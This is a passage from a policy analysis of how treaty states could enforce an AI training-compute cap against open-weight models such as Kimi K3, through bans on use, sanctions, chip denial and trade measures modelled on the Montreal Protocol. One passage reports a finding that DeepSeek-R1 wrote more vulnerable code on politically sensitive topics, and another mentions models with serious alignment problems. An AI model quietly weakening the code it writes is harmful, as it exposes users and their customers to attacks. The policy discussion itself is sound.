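The second precedent is a January 2025 rule on connected vehicles. It covers a category of technology rather than a named company: the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software that drives it. The rule prohibits these products from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, starting with software for model year 2027 cars. A similar rule for AI could cover every Chinese model above a certain test score, so a developer couldn't escape it by setting up a new company. Just Security suggests using government tests to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict,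 because published evidence would help the rule survive in court and persuade allies.

The vehicle rule took about ten months to go from first public notice to final text, whereas K3's weights were released eleven days after its launch. A rule for a whole category of models would have to be in force before a worrying release, and officials would have to test each new model quickly to decide whether the rule covered it. The vehicle rule also largely exempts open-source software. Weights are not source code, so the exemption might not apply to K3, but officials writing a similar rule for AI would have to decide whether to keep it.

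American courts might block a broad ban. In 2020, judges blocked Trump's orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. In the TikTok case, they relied on a provision of the emergency-powers law that protects the exchange of information. The ICTS programme is based on the same law. A court could treat a file of weights as information too, though it probably wouldn't treat a paid hosting contract that way.

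The greater difficulty for a training cap is that the ICTS power depends on where a product comes from. It covers only suppliers linked to a short list of adversaries, including China and Russia. If China joined the treaty and a company in South Korea or the Gulf published an above-cap model, the Commerce Department could restrict Chinese models but not the one that exceeded the cap. The United States would need a new law that covered models based on their training compute or ability, whatever their origin.

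### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act already applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies based outside the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

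Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties unless they pose a systemic risk. K3 probably wouldn't qualify in any case, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Under the guidelines, compute used for later training stages and for generating training data also counts towards the threshold, which could put K3 over it.

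A foreign company may publish a model above the threshold, even one trained with 10^26 FLOP, if it does the required testing and paperwork. If it doesn't, the Commission can order the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Moonshot's sales of about $300 million a year, 3% would be about $9 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. A company with no European assets might not pay, and a recall order would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

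The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, six days after the deadline for K3's weights. It does not appear to have used them against a foreign open-weight model yet, so nobody knows how well they work on a developer that ignores them.

The EU's rules for modified models are lenient compared with a compute cap. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For K3, that threshold would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the total the MIRI draft allows for a new model and about 30 times the draft's limit on post-training.

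European regulators have acted against DeepSeek's app, but on data protection grounds. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China without the safeguards that EU law requires.

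Neither regulator restricted DeepSeek's weights, which stayed available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They objected to data going to China, and someone who runs DeepSeek-R1 on a German server sends nothing there. A treaty aimed at dangerous abilities would instead focus on what the model can do, whether people used the app or a private copy, and the private copy would be harder to supervise.

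### Tracing a derivative to its source

Investigators can usually recognise a fine-tuned copy if they have both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, while fine-tuning changes most of the original weights only slightly. Developers can still dispute the result. In July 2025, anonymous analysts reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain parameters in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but Huawei denied copying the model. A treaty would need an agreed laboratory to settle such cases.

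If a company keeps its weights private, investigators have to rely on the model's behaviour. In 2024, Stanford students released Llama3-V, which turned out to be a copy of a Chinese model, MiniCPM. One clue was that it could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, a skill the Chinese team had taught MiniCPM using unpublished data. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The students apologised and withdrew the model. Developers could plant such a clue deliberately, but an outside company has no reason to do so for the treaty's inspectors.

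Distillation is harder to detect, because the new model has its own weights and may have learned from many sources. The developer of a closed model can search its records for customers who made suspicious numbers of requests. Even so, Axios reported that days after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Nobody has request records for a downloaded model. A laboratory that distilled K3 on its own computers would leave no evidence outside the building, so enforcing a ban would depend on staff reporting it.

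Repeated changes make a model's origin harder to define as well as harder to investigate. Tom's Hardware notes that companies mix foreign models with their own data until it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. The parties could replace the Senate bill's undefined "material part" with a numerical rule under which a fine-tuned model inherits all the compute used to train the original. A version of K3 fine-tuned with 10^22 FLOP would then count as slightly over 10^25 FLOP and exceed the MIRI cap. The rule would work less well for distillation, since it would be absurd for a small model trained on a few thousand of K3's answers to inherit all of K3's training compute.

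### How much American companies rely on Chinese models

The more companies have built on a model, the more a ban would cost. Nobody can count private copies, so most of the evidence of use comes from companies' own statements. Tom's Hardware reports that Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, uses GLM-5.2 and Kimi models in its products. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said they had helped cut its AI spending nearly in half while its use of AI rose sharply. Price is the obvious attraction. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, about 57 times as much. Fable 5 is, however, a stronger model.

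Other companies may depend on Chinese models without having chosen them. According to Just Security, the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both added models from Zhipu, so a business can end up using one through its programmers' software. Cloud companies don't always check the models they offer. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open models.

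A sudden ban would force companies that use the model to replace software and pay more, and some wouldn't know at first that it applied to them. A ban that started with new contracts and gave existing users a year to switch would cost them less. But a year is long enough for a dangerous model to do a lot of harm, so the parties might want a faster procedure for models that failed a safety test.

### Who would obey

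The main practical objection to a ban on use is Amodei's argument that it would burden the honest companies that obeyed it without stopping dangerous people, who would ignore it.

Most honest companies would probably obey the ban, because they have assets to lose and employees who might report them. Large companies would also ask their suppliers for written assurances that they comply. Compliance would be weakest among companies that could run the model privately and save a lot of money with it. Some companies would break the ban by accident, by using a coding tool that relies on the model or a mislabelled derivative of it.

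The claim about dangerous people is true of anyone who already has the file and the hardware. But many criminals don't have the eight-chip server that K3 needs, and would rather buy K3 by the token from a host with thousands of ordinary customers. If domestic hosts dropped the model, these criminals would have to use a foreign host or rent a server and set it up themselves. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $40 an hour, or $960 a day. That cost would put off a curious teenager but not a ransomware gang. A hosting ban would barely affect criminals who use smaller models, because people can run those on hardware they already own.

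The argument also assumes that the danger comes from people who mean harm. Amodei's own list of risks includes models with serious alignment problems, which could cause harm even when a respectable company uses them, as could ordinary security flaws. Just Security cites a finding by CrowdStrike, a security firm, that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the request involved topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A company that used this code could expose its customers to attacks without breaking any law.

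This assumption is even weaker under a training cap. Nearly all the laboratories that a cap is meant to slow are lawful businesses, so a ban that only lawful companies obeyed would still stop most of them from building on a published model that exceeds the cap.

How much this matters depends on whether most of the danger comes from criminals or from lawful companies. Suppose a ban cut use by lawful companies by 95% and use by criminals by 20%, and that harm fell in proportion. If criminals accounted for 90% of the expected harm, the ban would remove about 28% of it. If they accounted for only 30%, because the main danger was that laboratories would build something worse, the ban would remove about 73%. These figures are invented, but they show how a treaty's members could be right to adopt a ban even if Amodei was right to oppose one in 2026.

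Finally, the argument assumes that a ban would hurt defenders more than it helped them. If attackers kept K3 and security teams had to delete it, the teams would find it harder to anticipate attacks. The industry letter claims more broadly that open access helps people find flaws and build safeguards. Amodei doubts that it helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where producing a vaccine takes much longer than releasing a virus. The parties could reduce the harm to defenders by licensing security teams and safety researchers to keep copies, much as governments license laboratories to handle dangerous pathogens.

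### What a ban could protect

A ban's most reliable effect would be to keep an above-cap model out of large commercial services. Without a ban, a host could offer the model to millions of people at a low price, and software companies would build it into products that customers couldn't easily give up. Hosts are few and visible enough for an agency to check them regularly. A hosting ban would also remove one of the commercial reasons to publish, the revenue share that Moonshot wants from American cloud providers.

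A ban would also protect companies that kept to the cap. Suppose one company spent $50 million training the best model it could within the limit, while a rival spent $1 million fine-tuning a better foreign model. The rival would win most of the customers, and the first company would soon ask its government to let it train without limits. The parties could more easily keep their industries' support for the treaty if no domestic company could profit from a model that the treaty barred it from building.

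Without a ban on use, a company in a treaty state could fund a laboratory in a non-party to train a model above the cap and publish the weights, then download them at home. The parties could forbid their companies from funding such work, but they would struggle to prove who had paid for it. If no one in a treaty state could sell or build on the model, the company would gain much less from funding it.

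To be consistent, the ban would have to follow the treaty's own rules. The MIRI draft would leave existing American models in use, so banning K3 while allowing Fable 5 would look like protectionism and give outside states a good reason to distrust the treaty. The ban should therefore apply to any model trained above the cap after a fixed date, whoever trained it. Models trained with compute near the cap would need a separate rule based on test results.

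## Sanctions and the denial of chips

Unlike a ban on use, which restrains people in the treaty's member states, sanctions and chip controls target the outside developer or its government. Their effect depends mostly on timing. Before a company publishes a model trained with more compute than the cap allows, the parties can deny the company chips or threaten a penalty large enough to make it keep the weights private. Once the weights are public, these measures can only punish the company, slow its next model and deter others.

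### When a threat works

The threat of sanctions deters publication only if publishing makes sanctions much more likely. Suppose that publishing a model would earn a company $150 million more than keeping it closed, and that sanctions would cost it $1 billion. If the company expects a 50% chance of sanctions after publishing and a 10% chance otherwise, publishing adds $400 million to its expected losses, so it should keep the model closed. If it expects a 50% chance either way, publishing adds nothing to its expected losses, so it should publish.

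A company already under sanctions has little left to lose, so the treaty parties would do better to offer it relief. They could lift the sanctions for as long as the company kept private the weights of any model trained above the compute cap. The company would then risk losing that relief if it published them.

The company must also believe that the parties will carry out the threat. After a release, sanctions hurt the parties' own trade and goodwill and don't bring the weights back, so a government may be tempted not to impose them. The US has hesitated before. In 2025, a committee of several US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the administration had still not listed them by June 2026 because it feared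 friction with Beijing.

American officials threatened sanctions in the week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, but Moonshot still published the weights. The threat was poorly suited to deterring publication because the officials objected to how Moonshot had allegedly made the model. Keeping the weights private would not have undone any distillation or chip purchases, so Moonshot had little reason to think it would avoid punishment that way. To deter publication, the parties to a treaty would have to threaten sanctions for publication itself, before a developer had promised its customers a release date.

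### What the parties can take away

| Measure | What the target loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Property within the parties' reach, and business with their banks and companies | Does little to a developer with no foreign business |
| Export blacklisting | Goods, software and technology from the parties | Resellers and subsidiaries can hide the real buyer |
| Visa ban | Travel, study and work in the parties' territory | Keeps skilled researchers in the outside state |
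| Denial of chips | New hardware for training and for serving customers | Leaves existing, smuggled and home-made chips |
| Denial of cloud access | Rented hardware abroad | Requires data centres to know who their customers are |

An American asset freeze blocks whatever the target owns in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks usually cooperate because they need access to dollars. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot was considering a $5 billion share sale with Western banks. A freeze would probably drive those banks away and end Moonshot's talks about sharing revenue with American clouds. It would have little effect on a laboratory funded by its own government.

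Export blacklisting is narrower. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company anything that the US export regulations cover. Officials will deny these licences by default for seven companies that the Commerce Department listed in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A listing doesn't freeze money or stop Americans from using the company's products. Coinbase could therefore build on GLM-5.2 even though Zhipu, which developed the model, was on the list.

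MIRI includes visa bans among the ways to press a reluctant state. They take little effort to impose, but they could easily backfire by keeping that state's own AI researchers at home. MIRI also worries that a few researchers moving to an outside state could speed up its AI work disproportionately. The treaty's parties might gain more by inviting the outside state's researchers to leave, and MIRI already proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research.

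Only the last two measures physically limit the training of the next model. So far, Chinese developers have depended heavily on the American hardware that these measures can restrict. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that they trained 100 of the 103 models counted in one year on American hardware.

### What American law exempts

Most American sanctions rest on the same emergency-powers law as Trump's order against TikTok, so they are also limited by the Berman Amendment, which judges used to block that order. The amendment bars the president from restricting, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials". Congress added it in 1988 and extended it to every format and medium in 1994. The statute's examples include books, films and compact discs. No court appears to have settled whether model weights qualify. People use weights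 as a tool, so a judge might consider them more like a machine than a book or film.

The Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists when the two sides make their deal. On that reading, if Moonshot were sanctioned, an American could download the finished K3 but couldn't pay Moonshot to train a custom version.

Sanctions may also be hard to apply to a model that nobody owns. In 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, because North Korean hackers had used it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block the parts of the software that nobody could change or switch off, since they were nobody's property. A downloaded copy of K3 is also beyond its maker's control, but Moonshot keeps some rights under its licence, and a court might treat K3 differently for that reason. By the same reasoning,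 a model published with almost no conditions, such as GLM-5.2, would be harder to sanction than K3.

Export controls have a similar gap. The regulations don't cover technology or software that its owner has published without restricting further distribution, so even a blacklisted company can lawfully download American open models. In January 2025, the Biden administration created a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the control excluded open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration never enforced the control and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

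Governments have much more power over closed models than over open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). After 27 July, no order to Moonshot could have shut off K3 worldwide.

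The Commerce Department could rewrite its own exclusion, but only Congress could narrow the Berman Amendment, and the First Amendment would still limit both changes. If the United States joined a treaty, it would need to change these rules in the law implementing it, before any particular model became a concern.

### Measures against a state that has broken no promise

A state can respond to another state's conduct with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as refusing visas, ending aid or stopping chip sales, even if the target has breached no obligation. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation owed to the target, but is excused because the target broke international law first. Under the UN's Draft Articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, and it must be proportionate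 and, where possible, reversible. The state taking it must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first.

The parties could take countermeasures against a member that cheated, but an outside state that lets a company publish an above-cap model has done nothing illegal. Against that state, the parties may use only retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts, and they must check each measure against their other legal obligations to it. Refusing to sell it chips is usually lawful, subject to trade agreements. Freezing a private company's property could breach an investment treaty, and freezing a central bank's reserves could violate their immunity under international law.

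A binding Security Council decision would remove many of these limits. The UN Charter takes priority over other treaties, so the parties could carry out sanctions the Council ordered even where an investment treaty forbade them. Every UN member would have to take part, including non-parties that might otherwise sell chips to the target.

The Council could also put a duty on the outside state. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. If a similar resolution covered above-cap weights, a government that allowed a company to publish them would be in breach and open to countermeasures. The veto makes this realistic only against a state that no permanent member wants to protect.

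### Zhipu on the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Zhipu and its subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In July, Zhipu published GLM-4.5 under a permissive licence. The model has 32 billion active parameters, and Zhipu trained it on about 23 trillion tokens, which implies 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the MIRI cap. Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, then published GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June. By September, its GLM-5.3 was one of the strongest open models.

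Zhipu has not fully disclosed which chips it used for these models. It said it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Huawei chips, but its largest language models probably still depend on American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes a plan to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source said new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Those limits would hardly matter if Zhipu were training the model on Chinese hardware.

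The blacklist didn't stop Zhipu from publishing strong models. It may have slowed the company, but nobody knows what Zhipu would have built with unrestricted access to chips. It could also have made Zhipu more willing to release its models' weights, but Zhipu credits that change to DeepSeek-R1, which came out within a week of the listing. The United States did not list Zhipu for publishing models, and never offered to remove the company from the list if it stopped publishing them.

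### The accusations against Moonshot

According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios said on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused the company of distilling Fable 5, and said it had run a "sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models and had switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

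The Commerce Department was already investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies over their use of such chips, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported. Earlier that year, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's claims, but some of them are open to dispute. Distilling a model against its supplier's wishes breaks the terms of service, but it isn't obviously theft, though Anthropic calls it that. Buying GB300 servers would be a serious violation, but renting time on them in Thailand may have been legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes such rentals as a lawful route that the export controls didn't cover. The Commerce Department has since suggested that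 some of these rentals were always illegal, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Fable 5 was also offline for a time from 12 June, five weeks before K3's launch, which left Moonshot less time to copy it.

By early December, the United States had apparently neither frozen Moonshot's assets nor put it on the Entity List. It targeted the company's chip supply instead. On 24 November, it blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that investigators suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). It cited a risk of diversion but didn't state that any had taken place.

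### Cutting off rented chips

A more important change had already taken effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

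The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. One H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft requires registration. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost 13 months to reach 10^25. A Chinese company could stay below the American threshold and still exceed the strictest cap in six weeks, but training another model with as much compute as K3 would take about a year.

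The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At a late-November market price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, that money would buy about 21 million chip-hours. Had Moonshot used them all for training at 40% of peak speed, it could have performed nearly 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or six to seven times the estimated training compute of K3.

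People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. They also said that Zhipu was behind schedule partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. These forecasts came from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect. If they are right, denying chips could halve an outsider's pace. A developer that would otherwise catch up with a halted frontier in four to seven months would then need eight to fourteen.

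Denying chips may also make the next model more likely to be open. Moonshot publishes partly because it lacks the hardware to serve all its customers, and a tighter shortage strengthens that motive. A shortage also gives developers more reason to find efficient methods. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If companies publish such designs, developers everywhere can do more without exceeding the cap. The outside state would release fewer large models, but each might be easier to copy and run.

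### The MIRI ladder

MIRI starts from the denial of chips and proposes progressively harsher steps against states that stay outside:

1. The coalition refuses them AI chips and the machines that make chips.
2. It applies trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans to states that still won't join.
3. It uses cyberattacks to disrupt a project that is credibly moving towards superintelligence.
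4. It seizes or disables the project's hardware and, in extreme cases, destroys it.

Chip denial comes first because so few companies can make the hardware. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the coalition could call on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate the market for the fast memory AI chips need. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outside state's stock of chips would lose value each year. MIRI expects that a state with little hardware would need many years of research before better methods could make up for the shortage.

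MIRI's proposed treaty would also bar citizens and companies of its parties from funding, hosting or equipping banned research anywhere, or teaching others to do it. Researchers who moved abroad to do such research would risk arrest.

The upper steps follow from MIRI's belief that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. It would require every party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outside projects. Its 15-member council could decide by majority, so a single government could not block action, whereas under the MIRI draft it could.

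For open weights, the upper steps are useful only before publication. An attack on Moonshot's servers after 27 July could have delayed its next model but would have left K3 on computers around the world. The parties would therefore face pressure to strike during training, when they know least about what a model can do. MIRI reserves these steps for projects that credibly approach superintelligence, which excludes an ordinary commercial model. The annotated draft is less careful because it presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. This could expose a company like Moonshot to the same treatment as a secret military project.

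### Retaliation and the limits of chip denial

A powerful state can retaliate against sanctions. In June 2026, after the United States expanded a list of companies it links to China's military, China barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names MP Materials and USA Rare Earth among them. Retaliation can make the sanctioning state retreat. In November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths.

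The same risk applies to talks on AI safety. In July, Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, saw the Moonshot dispute as a threat to those talks. The US and China agreed to regular talks in September, but Washington had not yet carried out its threat against Moonshot.

The narrow supply chain gives the coalition power only if the right states join. MIRI thinks an outside country would find it very hard to make advanced chips if the United States, China and their close allies were all members. If China stayed out, the coalition would be restricting the state with the best chance of building its own supply chain, and each new restriction would give China another reason to try. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would have to stop it from getting chips that American companies design. The coalition could try to do this through Taiwanese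 and Dutch manufacturers, but they depend on American technology, and Taiwan depends on American military support.

Another article in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open weights and methods spread everywhere. This is a stronger objection to a policy of staying ahead of China than to a treaty. The parties to a cap want time, so a year's delay is valuable to them even if the outside state eventually catches up. They would need to use that year to bring that state into the treaty.

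### India and Pakistan after 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the tests did not break it. Both governments knew in advance that a 1994 American law, the Glenn Amendment, required the president to punish such tests by ending most aid, arms sales and government credit, and by opposing loans from the World Bank and similar institutions.

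Pakistan had less to lose from sanctions because the United States had already cut off most aid and arms sales in 1990 over the country's nuclear programme. President Clinton tried to make up for this by offering new aid if Pakistan held back, but its government thought it had to respond to India. A sanctioned AI company might feel the same pressure after a rival's release.

The Security Council condemned the tests in June and told both countries to stop, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States began easing its own sanctions within weeks. In July, Congress exempted credit for farm exports because American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan. Clinton waived more of the sanctions that autumn, and President Bush lifted the rest in September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

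India later won a larger concession than sanctions relief. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had founded in response to India's first test in 1974, exempted India from a ban on nuclear trade. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its weapons programme, opened them to inspection and repeated its promise not to test. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan received no such exemption. Neither country has tested again, though both had learned much of what they needed from earlier tests.

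The parties to a training cap could offer an outside state a similar bargain. They would sell it chips for supervised data centres, and in return it would promise to keep its companies from publishing above-cap weights. It would not have to join the treaty. This would weaken the treaty's authority somewhat, as the Indian exemption did, because other states would see that they can gain by holding out. The parties would also have to make the offer early. India's bombs stayed in India during the ten years it took to reach a settlement, but a company that published two models a year would have put twenty into circulation in that time.

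## Trade measures against states outside the treaty

A trade measure is a restriction on a non-party's commerce that is written into the treaty and ends when the state joins or complies. An outside government can therefore see in advance what restrictions it will face if it stays out and how to end them. Sanctions, by contrast, are usually a response to something a state or company has already done.

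Treaty members can use trade measures to encourage other states to join, by closing their markets to states that stay out. They can also use them to stop companies from moving production to those states, by refusing to buy what the companies would make there. A training cap could need both measures, since a state may prefer to stay outside, and an AI company may move its training runs to a country without a cap and sell the results back to members.

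### The ozone treaty

The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosols, fire extinguishers and electronics factories. According to UNEP's *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's copy of the original clause on trade with non-parties, the parties agreed to three steps:

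1. Within a year of the Protocol taking effect, they would ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties.
2. Within three years, they would list products containing the chemicals, and then ban imports of those products too.
3. Within five years, they would decide whether they could restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

The Montreal Protocol's first trade ban, on imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, began in January 1990, and the parties later banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties. The list of banned products containing the chemicals covered six groups, including vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and most aerosols. The parties never took the third step of restricting products made with the chemicals but not containing them. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that an expert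 panel looked for ways to detect the chemicals' use in manufacturing. Tests for traces would have cost far more than they were worth, and electronics cleaned with CFC solvents carried no detectable traces.

A state could escape the bans without joining. Under paragraph 8 of UNEP's current text of *Article 4*, the parties may trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits and it has supplied the data to show this. The accounting rules also gave exporting parties a reason to persuade their customers to join. The Protocol limits each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so those sales used up its own allowance.

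By 1997, 163 countries had joined the Montreal Protocol. The 24 still outside had a total population of about 120 million and no significant production of the chemicals it controlled. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the clearest case of trade pressure. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and staying outside the Protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets.

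Trade measures don't explain all of this. South Korea could also expect technical help and the ten-year grace period for developing countries, and multinational companies had made clear they were abandoning the chemicals. India and China said they would join only if they received enough financial help. In 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million to cover India and China. Hardly any developing country except Mexico had joined before then, even though the trade clause already existed. The OECD concludes that the fund was critical to bringing in India and China, and that the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else, because the market outside shrank with each new member.

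The Protocol seems to have achieved the second purpose too. The OECD found very few cases of factories moving abroad to escape the controls, and they had few places to go because almost every country had joined. Smuggling was a bigger problem, at an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year.

### Atlantic tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its member states. In the 1990s, ships registered in non-member states caught bluefin tuna without regard to those limits, and some of the fish went to Japan, a member. ICCAT (1994) told a working group to identify the responsible states each year from catch records, trade statistics and the documents that accompanied imported bluefin.

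ICCAT named Belize and Honduras in 1995. ICCAT (1996) then asked members to ban bluefin imports from both countries, arguing that members could not manage the stock by cutting their own catches unless non-members cooperated. A separate recommendation (ICCAT 1996) set a ban on bluefin from Panama to begin in January 1998 unless Panama could show that it had complied.

All three governments changed their behavior. NMFS, the American fisheries agency, reopened the US market to Panama's bluefin in January 2001. ICCAT (2001) noted that Honduras had joined the commission and sharply cut its registered tuna fleet, but members could not agree that year on whether Honduras was following the rules. In 2002, according to NMFS, they recommended lifting the bans on Honduran fish. ICCAT (2002) recommended the same for Belize after Belize passed new laws and tightened control of its vessels, though some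 concerns remained.

The reforms followed the bans, so trade pressure is a likely cause. These governments also had fairly little to lose by complying, because the ships they registered for a fee often belonged to foreigners. The fleets were harder to control. In 2000, Greenpeace said in a statement in Scoop's *Atlantic Tuna Commission Wins Major Battle Against Pirate Fishing* that about 280 large vessels were fishing illegally under five flags, including those of Belize and Honduras.

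A shipowner can avoid a ban on one country's fish by registering the ship in another. A chronology from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, shows that ICCAT also began to ban landings by individual non-member ships that had committed serious violations. An AI company could similarly change its home country, so a treaty should allow trade measures against individual companies as well as states.

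### Barrett on severe and credible threats

The economist Scott Barrett has examined whether other treaties could copy the Montreal Protocol. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a treaty must attract members, require them to change their behaviour substantially and make them comply, all at the same time. Progress on one often makes another harder. If negotiators add strong penalties, for example, governments may weaken the obligations to avoid being penalised.

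Barrett distinguishes trade restrictions that offset an outsider's cost advantage from those meant to force it to join. The second kind must be severe enough to outweigh the gain from staying out, but threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because its parties had their own reason to carry out the threat, since without the trade bans, production would have moved to outsiders and undone the parties' cuts. Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, although the trade ban on the chemicals themselves had legal force from 1990.

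The Montreal Protocol also had the unusual advantage of creating a market for CFC substitutes, which the companies that made CFCs were best placed to supply. A training cap offers AI companies no obvious substitute for larger models.

Penalties must also apply to members that break the rules, or a state could avoid them by joining and then ignoring its obligations. ICCAT, for example, banned bluefin imports from Equatorial Guinea, which was already a member.

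### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a group of countries that each adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to make countries join.

Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model with 15 countries and regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 or $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, tariffs of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff produced more than 90% of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside.

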